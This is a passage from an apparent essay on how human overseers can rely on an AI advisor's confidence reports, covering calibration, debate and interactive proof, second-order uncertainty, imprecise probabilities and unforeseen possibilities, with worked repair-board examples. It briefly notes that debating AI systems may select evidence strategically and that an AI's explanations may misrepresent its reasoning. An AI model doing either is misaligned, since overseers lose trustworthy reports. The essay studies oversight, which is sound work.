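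How well calibrated the reports must be therefore depends on the overseer's decision. For example, the exaggerating advisor misleads a board with a threshold of 0.9 but not one with a threshold of 0.6. If the overseer faces many decisions with different thresholds and cannot use the advisor's record to correct the reports, she needs nearly full calibration.

An overseer might also get good results without confidence reports. If 95% of an advisor's repairs worked, the board would gain 10 × 0.95 − 6 = 3.5 per proposal on average by approving everything. This would be sensible, but the board would approve good and bad advice at the same rate, so its approval would be a formality. Competence can replace calibration if the aim is good repairs, but for the board's decisions to depend on the merits of each case, it needs some signal that varies with those merits.

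### Checking the content instead

The overseer can get that signal without a confidence report if there is a way to check the advice itself. When two AI systems debate and one makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point out the faulty step. The judge may then have to assess only that step instead of the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues describe formal analyses in which an efficient algorithm oversees the exchange and needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim.

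Those analyses treat the human judgments as correct by definition. A board that cannot tell whether a weld will hold gains little from a debate that narrows the dispute to the weld. The debaters may also select their evidence strategically. Breaking an argument into small steps does not guarantee that people can judge the steps. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

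Interactive proof gives a firmer guarantee where it applies. One example from Zhang and colleagues is multiplying two large matrices, *A* and *B*. To check the AI's answer *C*, the overseer can pick a random list *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong, each check exposes the error with probability at least 1/2, so five independent checks all miss it with probability at most 1/32. If the overseer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct answer passes all five with probability at least about 0.95.

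The random test in Zhang and colleagues' protocol limits the risk from each false claim, whatever the AI does. A calibrated report gives a weaker assurance, because about one in five of the repairs rated at a 0.8 chance of success will fail, and the board doesn't know which. But the protocol covers only statements whose truth is decidable, and the board has no comparable test for the claim that a valve will hold for a year.

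Formal proof is stronger still, although the formal theorem may differ from the written one, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Outside mathematics, a proof covers only a mathematical model. Engineers can prove that a model of a pump has some property, but whether the real pump behaves like the model is an empirical question, so some uncertainty remains after the proof is complete.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the focus on confidence is misguided. They say that methods that estimate confidence from a model's own outputs measure its internal state, and that a systematic error in the training data can make the model consistently wrong. They propose "Knowledge Objects", structured records that set out an AI's reasoning with its evidence and limits. People would inspect and endorse these records, and later users could see who had validated what.

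In their main example, a senior engineer reviews the reasoning of a coding assistant. This could work well for code, but when a question can't be checked, nobody can do the engineer's job. An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues are right that an internal measure of confidence proves little by itself, which is a reason to test calibration by comparing confidence with outcomes.

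Checking methods can reduce the number of questions on which an overseer has to rely on confidence reports. They can also improve the reports, because an advisor that has passed several good checks may be justified in reporting a higher probability. But none of these methods can replace confidence reports on the questions that still can't be checked.

### Facts, stakes and what is good for people

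Even a perfectly calibrated report about whether a repair will work may leave the board unable to decide, because the stakes themselves depend on facts. Suppose that nine in ten failed repairs cause a leak, which costs 2, and one in ten causes a flood, which costs 42. The average cost of a failure is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 42 = 6,

so the threshold is 0.6. If four in ten failures caused a flood, the average cost would be 18 and the threshold about 0.82. The board should then refuse even the better repairs. It can decide for itself how bad a flood would be, but how often a failed repair leads to one is an engineering question. The premise that the overseer can judge the stakes is therefore only partly true.

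The board can deal with this by asking for a probability for each consequence and deciding for itself how much each one matters. But it should be careful, because an overseer can trust an expert's probability for each outcome and still expect to lose by following its recommendation. Dorst and colleagues construct an option with three possible outcomes, worth 29, −3 and −13. Their overseer gives these outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so she expects to lose 0.26 by accepting. The expert always recommends accepting, because it expects a gain of at least 0.3 whichever probabilities it turns out to hold. Yet whenever the overseer learns that the expert gives an outcome at least a certain probability, her own probability for that outcome is at least that high.

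She trusts the expert about each probability in this sense, but would still be wrong to let it choose. Total Trust rules out this case because it applies to the estimated payoff as well as to the separate probabilities. Calibration of the complete list of probabilities would also rule it out. An advisor with a good record on both leaks and floods may therefore still need a test of its combined estimates.

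Other reports concern questions that no engineering record could settle. Suppose the advisor says there is a 90% chance that moving a village away from a river will be good for the villagers. Nobody can test this until someone decides what "good" means. Perhaps 90% of such moves raise incomes but only 40% leave people happier. If the advisor chooses income as the measure, it makes a value judgment, and a calibrated probability of higher income cannot show that the judgment was right.

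Some people want advisors to make such judgments. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares a good AI advisor to a doctor, who serves the patient's health rather than strictly the patient's preferences and has duties to public health that can override both. This standard is partly a safeguard against advisors telling people what they want to hear. The paper treats the right balance between these duties as an open question. Such an advisor might be more useful than one that only forecasts, but the overseer's values would no longer fully govern the decision. To keep that control, she has to define success in factual terms before she asks for a probability.

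### The rubber-stamp objection

A critic could accept everything so far and still object that the board exercises no judgment. If it approves every repair rated above 0.6 and refuses the rest, a few lines of code could replace it. Its members don't have to think about the repairs and wouldn't notice if a report were wrong.

The usual reply is that someone would have to choose the 0.6 threshold for the code. Given the same honest reports, a board that loses 0.5 from a failure should approve every repair, one that loses 6 should approve half of them, and one that loses 36 should approve none. These decisions differ only because the boards have different amounts at stake. A board that sets the threshold has authority over risk, much as a city council that sets a speed limit has real authority over traffic without ever inspecting a car.

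The board may also have work to do on individual proposals. A failed repair could do far more harm during a heatwave than in spring, so the right threshold may change from month to month. The board may also know things about its crews or finances that the advisor does not. If it never reconsiders the threshold or contributes what it knows, the objection becomes much stronger. The objection is also stronger if the advisor reports 0.95 for nearly everything, because any threshold the board is likely to choose will then produce the same decisions.

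The reply is convincing about values, but it does not answer the complaint that the board cannot catch the advisor's mistakes. If the advisor reports 0.8 for a repair whose true chance is 0.2, the board will approve it at a threshold of 0.6 and lose an average of 4. Setting the threshold more thoughtfully would not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the advisor's reports with the results of many repairs, and that person needs the power to stop the board from relying on the reports.

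## What a single probability leaves out

Suppose the board receives two new proposals, and the advisor gives each a 0.5 probability of success. The first is to refit a common type of pump. Engineers have refitted thousands of these pumps, and about half of the refits worked. The second is to repair a valve whose housing is made of one of two alloys that look alike. The repair has a 0.9 chance of working if the housing is the good alloy and a 0.1 chance if it is the bad one. The advisor assigns each alloy a probability of 0.5, so it reports 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

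### Chance and ignorance

The pump's 0.5 describes how such refits turn out, while the valve's 0.5 comes from the advisor's ignorance of the alloy. Machine learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Further information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*). The advisor's uncertainty about the valve is also second-order, because the advisor is unsure what the right probability is.

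A calibrated probability does not show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a calibrated program may give heads a 50% chance because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what the advisor can observe. Bengs and colleagues count a lack of informative features as one source of aleatoric uncertainty. If someone invented a scanner that showed which pumps would fail after a refit, the pump's 0.5 would reflect ignorance too. The board only needs to know what it could find out before it has to act, not whether the world is fundamentally random.

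### Weight and resilience

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), between the probability of a conclusion and the "weight" of the argument for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, he wrote, but it always increases the weight, because we then have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He thought we can compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*, where he warned against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to his footnote there, which explains that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable".

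Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence" shows why a probability alone cannot express the weight of the evidence behind it. If you know nothing about a coin, you might give heads a probability of 1/2. After a million tosses, half of them heads, you would still say 1/2, even though you have learned a great deal about the coin. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, answers the paradox by measuring weight through imprecision, an approach Henry Kyburg suggested. On this approach, the tosses narrow the range of probabilities that the evidence allows, while the middle of the range stays the same.

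A second measure is resilience, which is how little a probability would change given new evidence. Suppose engineers repair another valve from the same batch, with the same alloy, and the repair works. The advisor is now 90% sure that the alloy is the good one, and its probability for the next valve rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. One more successful pump refit, added to thousands of others, would barely change its probability for the next refit.

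Weight and resilience usually rise together, but more evidence can also make a report less resilient. Suppose the advisor is initially 99% sure of the good alloy and reports 0.89. After two trial repairs fail, it is only 55% sure and reports 0.54. A third trial would move the report to 0.83 or 0.20, whereas the first trial could not have taken it below 0.83. A board deciding whether to investigate further should ask about resilience, because the amount of evidence already collected may mislead it.

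### When one number is enough

There is a good argument that none of this should matter to the board. If *θ* is the unknown chance that a repair will work, the expected gain from approving it is

E(10*θ* − 6) = 10 E(*θ*) − 6.

The result depends only on the average of *θ*. Both proposals have an average of 0.5, so approving either one is worth −1 and the board should refuse both. The same reasoning applies to any single choice among fixed options whose payoffs depend only on whether the repair works. A board that turned down a repair at 0.7 just because the estimate was based on little evidence would give up an average gain of 1.

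But the argument depends on the board having fixed options and deciding only once. Suppose the board can also pay 0.5 for a test that reveals the true chance. Testing the pump would waste money, since the board already knows its chance. For the valve, half of the time the test reveals a chance of 0.9, so the board approves and gains 3 on average. The other half of the time it reveals a chance of 0.1, so the board refuses. The test therefore brings in 1.5 on average, or 1.0 after its cost.

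| Choice | Pump: chance of 0.5 | Valve: chance of 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse now | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, then decide | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The board cannot tell from a report of 0.5 which column it is in. Knowing that the advisor is ignorant of the chance isn't enough to justify paying for the test either, because a test is worth buying only if its result could move the probability across the action threshold. If the valve's chance were 0.55 with one alloy and 0.45 with the other, the board would refuse the repair whatever the test showed, so it should not pay for the test.

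The board can also learn by acting. Suppose two valves are made of the same unknown alloy. Repairing the first loses 1 on average, but the repair works half the time. If it works, the probability that the second repair will succeed rises to 0.82, which makes the second repair worth 2.2. The two-step plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 0.1, so the board should approve a first repair it would refuse if there were only one valve. With more valves of the same kind, the first repair becomes much more valuable.

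*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar choices in medicine. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis is ambiguous may gather more evidence. She may also vary her advice across similar patients so that she doesn't make the same mistake with all of them.

### A hundred approvals at 90%

Suppose the advisor reports a 0.9 probability of success for each of a hundred repairs and the board approves them all. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, about ten will fail, and rarely fewer than 4 or more than 16. With ten failures, the board gains 90 × 4 − 10 × 6 = 300.

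The repairs might instead all depend on one assumption about corrosion that has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the assumption holds, all hundred repairs work and the board gains 400. If it is wrong, they all fail and the board loses 600. The average gain is still 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 600 = 300, and each report of 0.9 is still correct.

A board that cares only about the average gain can ignore the difference. But an installation that can run with ten broken valves may have to shut down with a hundred, and then a hundred failures do far more than a hundred times the harm of one. The board may want to approve fewer repairs at once, or choose some that rest on a different assumption, but it can't tell this from a list of separate probabilities. An AI advisor that serves many boards could create the same problem on a larger scale, since one gap in its knowledge may affect all of them.

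Correlated failures also make a track record less informative. A board that has seen 320 of 400 repairs work can place the success rate between roughly 0.76 and 0.84 only if the results are independent. If repairs succeed or fail together in batches of a hundred, the 400 results amount to only four independent observations.

Correlation and ignorance are closely connected mathematically. Suppose two repairs share the same unknown chance *θ* and are otherwise independent. Then

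P(both work) = E(*θ*²) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The probability that both repairs will work is 0.25 for two pumps and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 for two valves with the same alloy. The board can therefore learn how ignorant the advisor is by asking for the probability that two similar repairs will both work. This question is about events that the board may later observe, unlike a question about the advisor's state of knowledge.

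### Learning from single outcomes

Developers usually train a model on cases with one known outcome each and penalise it for inaccurate predictions. If the penalty is a proper scoring rule, the model learns to report honest probabilities. Several research groups have tried to teach models second-order reports in the same way. The model reports a distribution over possible probabilities, and its penalty is the average score across that distribution.

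Bengs and colleagues show that this method rewards false certainty. Suppose the advisor honestly reports that the valve repair has either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of working, each equally likely. If the repair works, the Brier scores for the two possibilities are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. The average is the same if the repair fails. Reporting with certainty that the chance is 0.5 would get a better (lower) score of 0.25. The honest report scores 0.16 worse, which is the variance between its two possibilities. A model trained this way will therefore report the chance with full certainty, however little data it has seen.

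Some methods add a second penalty for reports that are too certain, but the size of that penalty then largely determines how much uncertainty the model reports. Bengs and colleagues simulated a learner that estimates the bias of a fair coin, and measured its reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 to about 10. With a very small penalty, the learner was completely certain after ten tosses. With the largest penalty, its uncertainty was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses, even though that many tosses are enough to estimate the coin's bias almost exactly.

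*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, a later paper by the same researchers (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), concludes that no other scoring method seems to make honesty about ignorance an advisor's best strategy. An advisor who is sure that the chance is 0.5 and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 both expect the repair to work half of the time, so they expect the same score for any given report. No scoring method based on a single outcome can therefore give each of them a strictly better expected score for telling the truth. Applying the Brier score to the average of the reported distribution rewards an honest average, but the advisor can then report any spread it likes.

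Bengs and colleagues infer that a second-order report has to rest partly on a prior, the assumptions a model starts with before it sees the data. Two honest advisors with the same data could then report different amounts of ignorance. Wrong assumptions can also hide ignorance. A common way to estimate ignorance is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. In a test by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble trained on plenty of data gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where its predictions were wrong, because the models all missed the same pattern.

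### Two answers per case

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives 50% to every scan in a group that it cannot tell apart. Perhaps all of these scans are truly ambiguous, or perhaps half clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not. Having more than one outcome per case makes it much easier to tell which is true.

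If only one doctor labels each scan, both groups get equal numbers of "cast" and "no cast" labels, and no analysis of the labels can tell the groups apart. If two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans but on none of the clear ones.

This also means that a second-order report can be correct or incorrect. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the distribution of chances it reports matches the actual distribution of chances among all the cases that receive that report. For the clear scans, the correct report would be "0 or 1, each equally likely". They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those cases. Checking the entire distribution takes many labels per case, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of labels per case.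 But two labels per case are enough to separate chance from ignorance if uncertainty is measured by variance.

Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. Their comparison is with a student who peeks at someone else's answer. An expert gains nothing from peeking, so if seeing the first answer changes the model's second prediction, there was something the model didn't know. For each possible answer they measure

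(probability before peeking) × (probability after peeking at that answer − probability before).

For the valve, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is again the variance, and for the pump it is zero. They prove that a model with calibrated predictions for pairs also gives correct averages and variances for the underlying chances. In their experiments, the method estimated uncertainty about ambiguous images better than several existing methods. It also reliably detected false statements in an artificial language task.

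The second answer has to come from the same case, or from one that shares the same unknown chance. Valves from one batch can meet this requirement, but Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a patient's health outcome occurs only once. A decision to relocate a village also happens only once. Expert labels are a doubtful substitute for outcomes when the advisor knows more than the experts. Two engineers may agree about a weld because they share a mistaken theory, and a model trained on their answers would learn to give the wrong answer with certainty.

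### Auditing a report of ignorance

When pairs are available, the board can audit second-order reports with little mathematics. Suppose the advisor reports an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 for many pairs of valves. Both repairs should then work in about 41% of the pairs. If both work in only 25%, the advisor was wrong to say that the chances varied. A hundred independent pairs would usually be enough to tell these two rates apart.

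A general audit is harder, because each report may contain a different average and variance. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, add a small amount of random noise to the reports and then fit smooth curves to the paired outcomes. They show that with *n* pairs, the inaccuracy of the estimated second-order calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. No method can do substantially better in their setting. They also use the curves to correct the advisor's averages and variances. The guarantee applies only to the reports with the noise added. Without smoothing of this kind, the estimate may stay inaccurate however many pairs the auditor collects.

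Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test of calibration within groups that needs only one outcome per case. The test groups cases that have the same complete second-order report and requires the success rate in each group to equal the average of that report. An advisor would fail if repairs it gave a 0.5 probability of success worked 60% of the time when it claimed to know the chance and 40% of the time when it admitted ignorance.

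Hoarau presents the test as a check on whether reported ignorance is trustworthy, but it is weaker than the one Ahdritz and colleagues use. It ensures only that the average is right for each level of reported ignorance. Checking whether the ignorance is real requires repeated outcomes. An advisor that said "0.9 or 0.1" about every pump would pass, because half of the refits work and its report averages 0.5. The board would then buy worthless tests on its advice.

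### Reporting a range

The advisor's report on the valve assumes that the two alloys are equally likely, which may be arbitrary if the advisor has no evidence about them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the evidence gives an 80% probability that the right answer is either Peter or John but doesn't favor either one. Ordinary probability theory still requires dividing the 80% between them. The advisor could avoid making up a division by reporting that the valve repair's chance of working is between 0.1 and 0.9.

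Philosophers and statisticians call such reports imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares them to the opinions of a committee whose members each have a precise probability for everything. The committee's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any member holds. In machine learning, according to *probly* (2026), such sets of probabilities are an alternative to the more common second-order distributions. Conformal prediction sets, which list several answers and include the right one at a chosen rate, do not clearly separate chance from ignorance.

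Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the classic argument for imprecise probabilities. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A probability range from 0 to 2/3 for blue, combined with a dislike of unknown odds, can explain both choices.

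These choices are weak evidence about what is rational. The pattern appears less often in some experiments than in others, and people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, which would often be sensible in real life. The philosopher Mark Kaplan gives a better argument, that someone who adopts a precise probability on thin evidence is "not giving evidence its due". The statistician Peter Walley likewise distinguishes a correct but unknown probability from an indeterminate one.

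The usual objection to ranges is that they lead to indecision. If the chance is between 0.1 and 0.9, approving the valve repair is worth anything from −5 to 3, so some probabilities in the range favor approving and others favor refusing. A critic might reply that the board must do something, and that its choice will reveal which option it preferred. The philosopher James Joyce answers that a choice doesn't always reveal what someone wants. Indecision also differs from indifference, because an extra gain of 0.1 for approving would settle the matter for an indifferent board but not for an undecided one.

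Ranges can also lead to bad choices. Adam Elga illustrates this with two bets on the same uncertain claim. The first loses 10 if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the claim's probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value of either bet alone could be as low as −7.5. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest possible expected value will refuse both. She can avoid this by evaluating the bets together, but only if she knows that both will be offered.

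New information can even widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin without looking, and then learn that it landed heads if and only if the valve has the good alloy. Your probability for heads was 0.5, but if your probability for the good alloy ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, your probability for heads now does too. Bradley, in a doctoral thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, defends imprecise probabilities against this objection. Elkin is also sympathetic to them but finds shortcomings in them when people reason from experience. One known difficulty is that a committee whose members start with every probability between 0 and 1 will still cover nearly the whole range after any number of observations.

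A range is still useful when the same choice is best throughout it. Let *q* be the probability that the valve has the good alloy. Buying the test is worth 3*q* − 0.5, approving at once is worth 8*q* − 5, and refusing is worth 0, so the test is the best choice whenever *q* is between about 0.17 and 0.9. If an advisor can say only that *q* is between 0.2 and 0.8, the board can still decide to buy the test, and the advisor doesn't have to invent a precise figure.

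### How sure is the advisor of its own uncertainty?

After the board asks how sure the advisor is of its 0.5, it can ask how sure the advisor is of that answer, and so on without end. It can still ask the first question without pursuing the rest, because a third-order report is useful only if the board could act on it.

Suppose the advisor isn't certain that the valve's alloy matters. It gives a 50% probability that the chance is 0.9 or 0.1, as before, and a 50% probability that it is 0.5 with either alloy. These combine into a single distribution, with a probability of 0.25 for a chance of 0.9, 0.5 for a chance of 0.5 and 0.25 for a chance of 0.1. The test now brings in 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 on average, or 0.25 after its cost. The board can calculate this from the combined distribution without knowing how the advisor arrived at it.

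The extra level would matter if the board could first ask a metallurgist whether the alloy makes any difference. The board would then buy the test only if the answer was yes, which would raise its average gain from 0.25 to 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, so it should pay the metallurgist up to 0.25. If there is nobody to ask, the board can stop at the combined distribution. None of these levels would help if the housing were made of a third alloy the advisor had never considered.

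## Possibilities the advisor has not considered

Suppose a batch of valves has housings made of a third alloy, and repairs to these valves work 55% of the time. The advisor knows only about the good alloy, for which repairs work 90% of the time, and the bad alloy, for which they work 10% of the time, and it considers the two equally likely. The third alloy is an unknown unknown, a possibility missing from the advisor's hypotheses.

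Engineers repair 100 of these valves, and 55 of the repairs work. Each success multiplies the odds of the good alloy by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each failure divides them by 9. With ten more successes than failures, the odds reach 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The advisor is now almost certain that the valves are made of the good alloy and reports 0.9 for the next repair. The board expects to gain 3 from approving that repair but will lose 0.5 on average.

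Asking about second-order uncertainty would only mislead the board further. Before the repairs, the advisor would have reported a variance of 0.16. Now it reports almost none, and it would advise against paying for a test of the alloy. Its probabilities for the two alloys must add up to 1, so evidence against the bad alloy counts in favor of the good one. A distribution over chances also assigns all its probability to the hypotheses on the advisor's list, as does a distribution over such distributions, so neither leaves any for a possibility the advisor has not considered.

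### The least bad hypothesis

The advisor has made no error in its arithmetic. According to a result that *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) credits to Berk (1966), Bayesian updating eventually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, even if none of them is true. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If repairs really work with chance *p* and a hypothesis puts the chance at *q*, the divergence is

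*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.55, this is about 0.41 for the good alloy and 0.63 for the bad one, so the advisor settles on the good alloy. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for richer models with infinitely many hypotheses. A longer list therefore helps only if it includes a hypothesis closer to the truth.

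If the true chance were 0.5, both alloys would be equally far from the truth, but the advisor would probably still become confident in one of them. After 100 repairs, there is a 92% chance that successes and failures differ by at least two, which is enough to make the advisor at least 98.8% sure of one alloy. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8.

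Neuroscientists saw this happen when they compared models of how brain cells connect. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, they took a wiring diagram generated from a known model and removed that model from the candidates. The probability gathered on one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly. Almost all the models that ended up with zero probability were among those least like the true one, so the analysis could still rule out bad explanations.

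A board that sees the results can catch the advisor's error. If the alloy is good, about 90 of 100 repairs should succeed, and the probability of 55 or fewer successes is less than one in a billion billion. Bayesian comparison doesn't reveal this error because it only measures how well the hypotheses fit the results relative to each other. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* warns that the winner's absolute performance "may well be abysmal". Suppose ten repairs in a row work, and the advisor compares the hypothesis that the chance of success is exactly 0.1 with the hypothesis that it is somewhere below 0.1. The results favor 0.1 by 11 to 1, even though the probability of ten successes in a row at that rate is only one in ten billion.

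A calibration record supplies the missing comparison by showing that repairs reported at 0.9 confidence succeed 55% of the time, but it can show this only after the board has approved many of them.

### Keeping probability for "something else"

The advisor could set aside a probability of 0.01 for "some other alloy". To update this figure, it needs the probability of 55 successes in 100 if the housing is some other alloy. That probability depends on which alloys nobody has thought of and how likely each one is, so the advisor has to make an assumption.

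If the advisor assumes that any other alloy is as weak as the bad one, the reserved 1% shrinks to almost nothing, along with the probability of the bad alloy. If it assumes that another alloy's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the 1% grows to near certainty, and the advisor correctly reports a chance of about 0.55 that the next repair will succeed. The second assumption is a sensible precaution, but it amounts to adding a definite hypothesis about success rates to the list, so it would not cover a repair that works and then contaminates the water.

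Philosophers call the hypothesis "something else" the catch-all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson quotes Wesley Salmon on its "utter intractability". Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggest giving it an indefinite probability or none at all. The advisor's other probabilities would then hold only on the assumption that the truth is on its list.

De Canson replies that we can have evidence about a possibility without being able to describe it. In her example, a person who has heard only of novels and poetry collections receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature, and so has good reason to think the book is something else. She also imagines a layperson who hears from a physicist about two candidate theories and understands neither any better than the option "other". The board is much like this layperson, because the names on the advisor's list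 may mean as little to it as "something else" does.

These examples show that an advisor can have grounds for choosing the size of the reserve. But how it should update the reserve after 55 successes in 100 still depends on what it assumes about the alloys it has not thought of.

### Beliefs after a discovery

Now suppose a metallurgist tells the advisor about the third alloy. Ordinary Bayesian updating only narrows a list of possibilities, so it has no rule for adding one. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same:

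P_new(*A*) / P_new(*B*) = P_old(*A*) / P_old(*B*).

If the advisor gives the third alloy a probability of 0.2, the other two each fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø respond that standard Bayesian theory does not determine a person's initial probabilities either.

The rule is reasonable when the discovery doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare, but sometimes it does. Suppose the advisor considered the good alloy four times as likely as the bad one because of the label, and had never considered that a supplier might relabel old stock. Once it considers this, the label is weaker evidence and the ratio should fall. De Canson lists several philosophers who reject the rule.

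An overseer would also find it hard to check whether an advisor follows the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) considers cases in which people learn of a new possibility and receive new evidence together. Their beliefs then change for both reasons, so even someone who follows the rule may end up with different ratios.

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after the discovery, but the board has to decide before it. A later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), adds a "none of the above" consequence with its own probability and value. One example is a new medication that may have side effects nobody can yet describe. The value assigned to this consequence reflects whether the decision maker fears the unknown or finds it exciting.

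This would let the board keep control of one part of the problem. Suppose the advisor gives a 3% probability to some unforeseen consequence and otherwise reports a 0.8 chance of success. If the board values the unforeseen consequence at *u*, approval is worth

0.97 × 2 + 0.03*u* = 1.94 + 0.03*u*.

The board should approve unless it thinks the average loss from an unforeseen consequence would exceed about 65. It may struggle to estimate that loss. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) suggests using the value of similar foreseen events, which works only if the unforeseen consequence turns out to resemble those events. The board also needs some basis for the 3%.

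### Counting past surprises

The board could estimate this figure from how often it has been surprised before. Suppose it has investigated *n* failed repairs and found *k* different causes. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a formula for the probability that the next case will be of a new kind:

(α*k* + β) / (*n* + β).

Here β reflects how strongly one expects novelty at the outset, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) reflects how much past novelties raise the expectation of more. The oldest version, by Augustus De Morgan in 1838, sets α to 0 and β to 1. Biologists use similar formulas to estimate the chance of finding new species. Schipper shows that this family of formulas satisfies reverse Bayesianism, so when a new cause turns up, the relative probabilities of the known causes stay the same.

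If the board has found 10 causes among 50 failures, De Morgan's version gives a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, that the next failure will have a new cause. Setting α to 0.5 raises the probability to 6/51, or about 12%. Schipper treats α and β as expressions of a person's beliefs, which an observer could infer from that person's choices. Two reasonable people could therefore get very different answers from the same record.

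The formula also assumes that the order of past cases doesn't matter, which is plausible if each case arises in much the same way. The assumption fails if the advisor starts proposing new kinds of repair. And the formula estimates only how often surprises occur, so after ten minor surprises the board would still know little about whether the eleventh will be a disaster.

A more direct method is to audit the advisor's reserve. Before each repair, the board could require the advisor to list every cause of failure it considers possible and give a probability for "none of these". If the advisor gives "none of these" a 2% probability and 5 of the next 50 failures have causes that weren't on the list, the reserve is probably too small. The board can check this calibration without knowing in advance what the unlisted causes might be, but someone has to be able to identify the true causes afterwards.

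### Choices that do tolerably under every model

The board could also look for an option that doesn't depend on the advisor having the right list of possibilities. For example, the board might be able to replace the whole housing for a net gain of 1, whatever the old one was made of.

| Option | Good alloy | Bad alloy | Third alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the valve | 3 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Replace the housing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
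| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An advisor that is certain the housing is made of the good alloy will recommend the repair. A cautious board that compares the worst results will replace the housing, giving up a gain of 2 if the advisor was right. This also protects the board against an alloy missing from the table, because the result of replacing the housing does not depend on the old alloy. Comparing worst cases would not have guaranteed this protection on its own, since the board can only compare the cases someone has listed.

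Prediction sets, which list several possible answers, have the same weakness. Hullman and colleagues note that these sets suit decision makers who want the best worst-case result. But a model that builds its sets from a fixed list of diagnoses cannot include a disease that isn't on the list. The promised success rate also depends on new cases being statistically interchangeable with past ones.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, apply the cautious approach to the advisor itself. In their model, a person and an AI each receive a noisy signal about the truth. The person can easily compare the AI's forecasts with her own, but she doesn't know how closely they track the truth, because outcomes are hard to observe. She wants a rule for using the AI that never does worse on average than ignoring it, however good or bad the AI is within the range she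 considers possible.

If she knew the AI's quality, she could benefit from any new information it provided. When she doesn't, the answer depends heavily on whether the two of them make the same mistakes. She first removes from the AI's signal the part that she could have predicted from her own, then adjusts her forecast by a small multiple of what is left. This is certain to help if the AI's signal has at least some minimum correlation with the truth and its errors have zero or negative correlation with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she has a guarantee only if

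γ < δ × (share of the variance in her signal that is noise),

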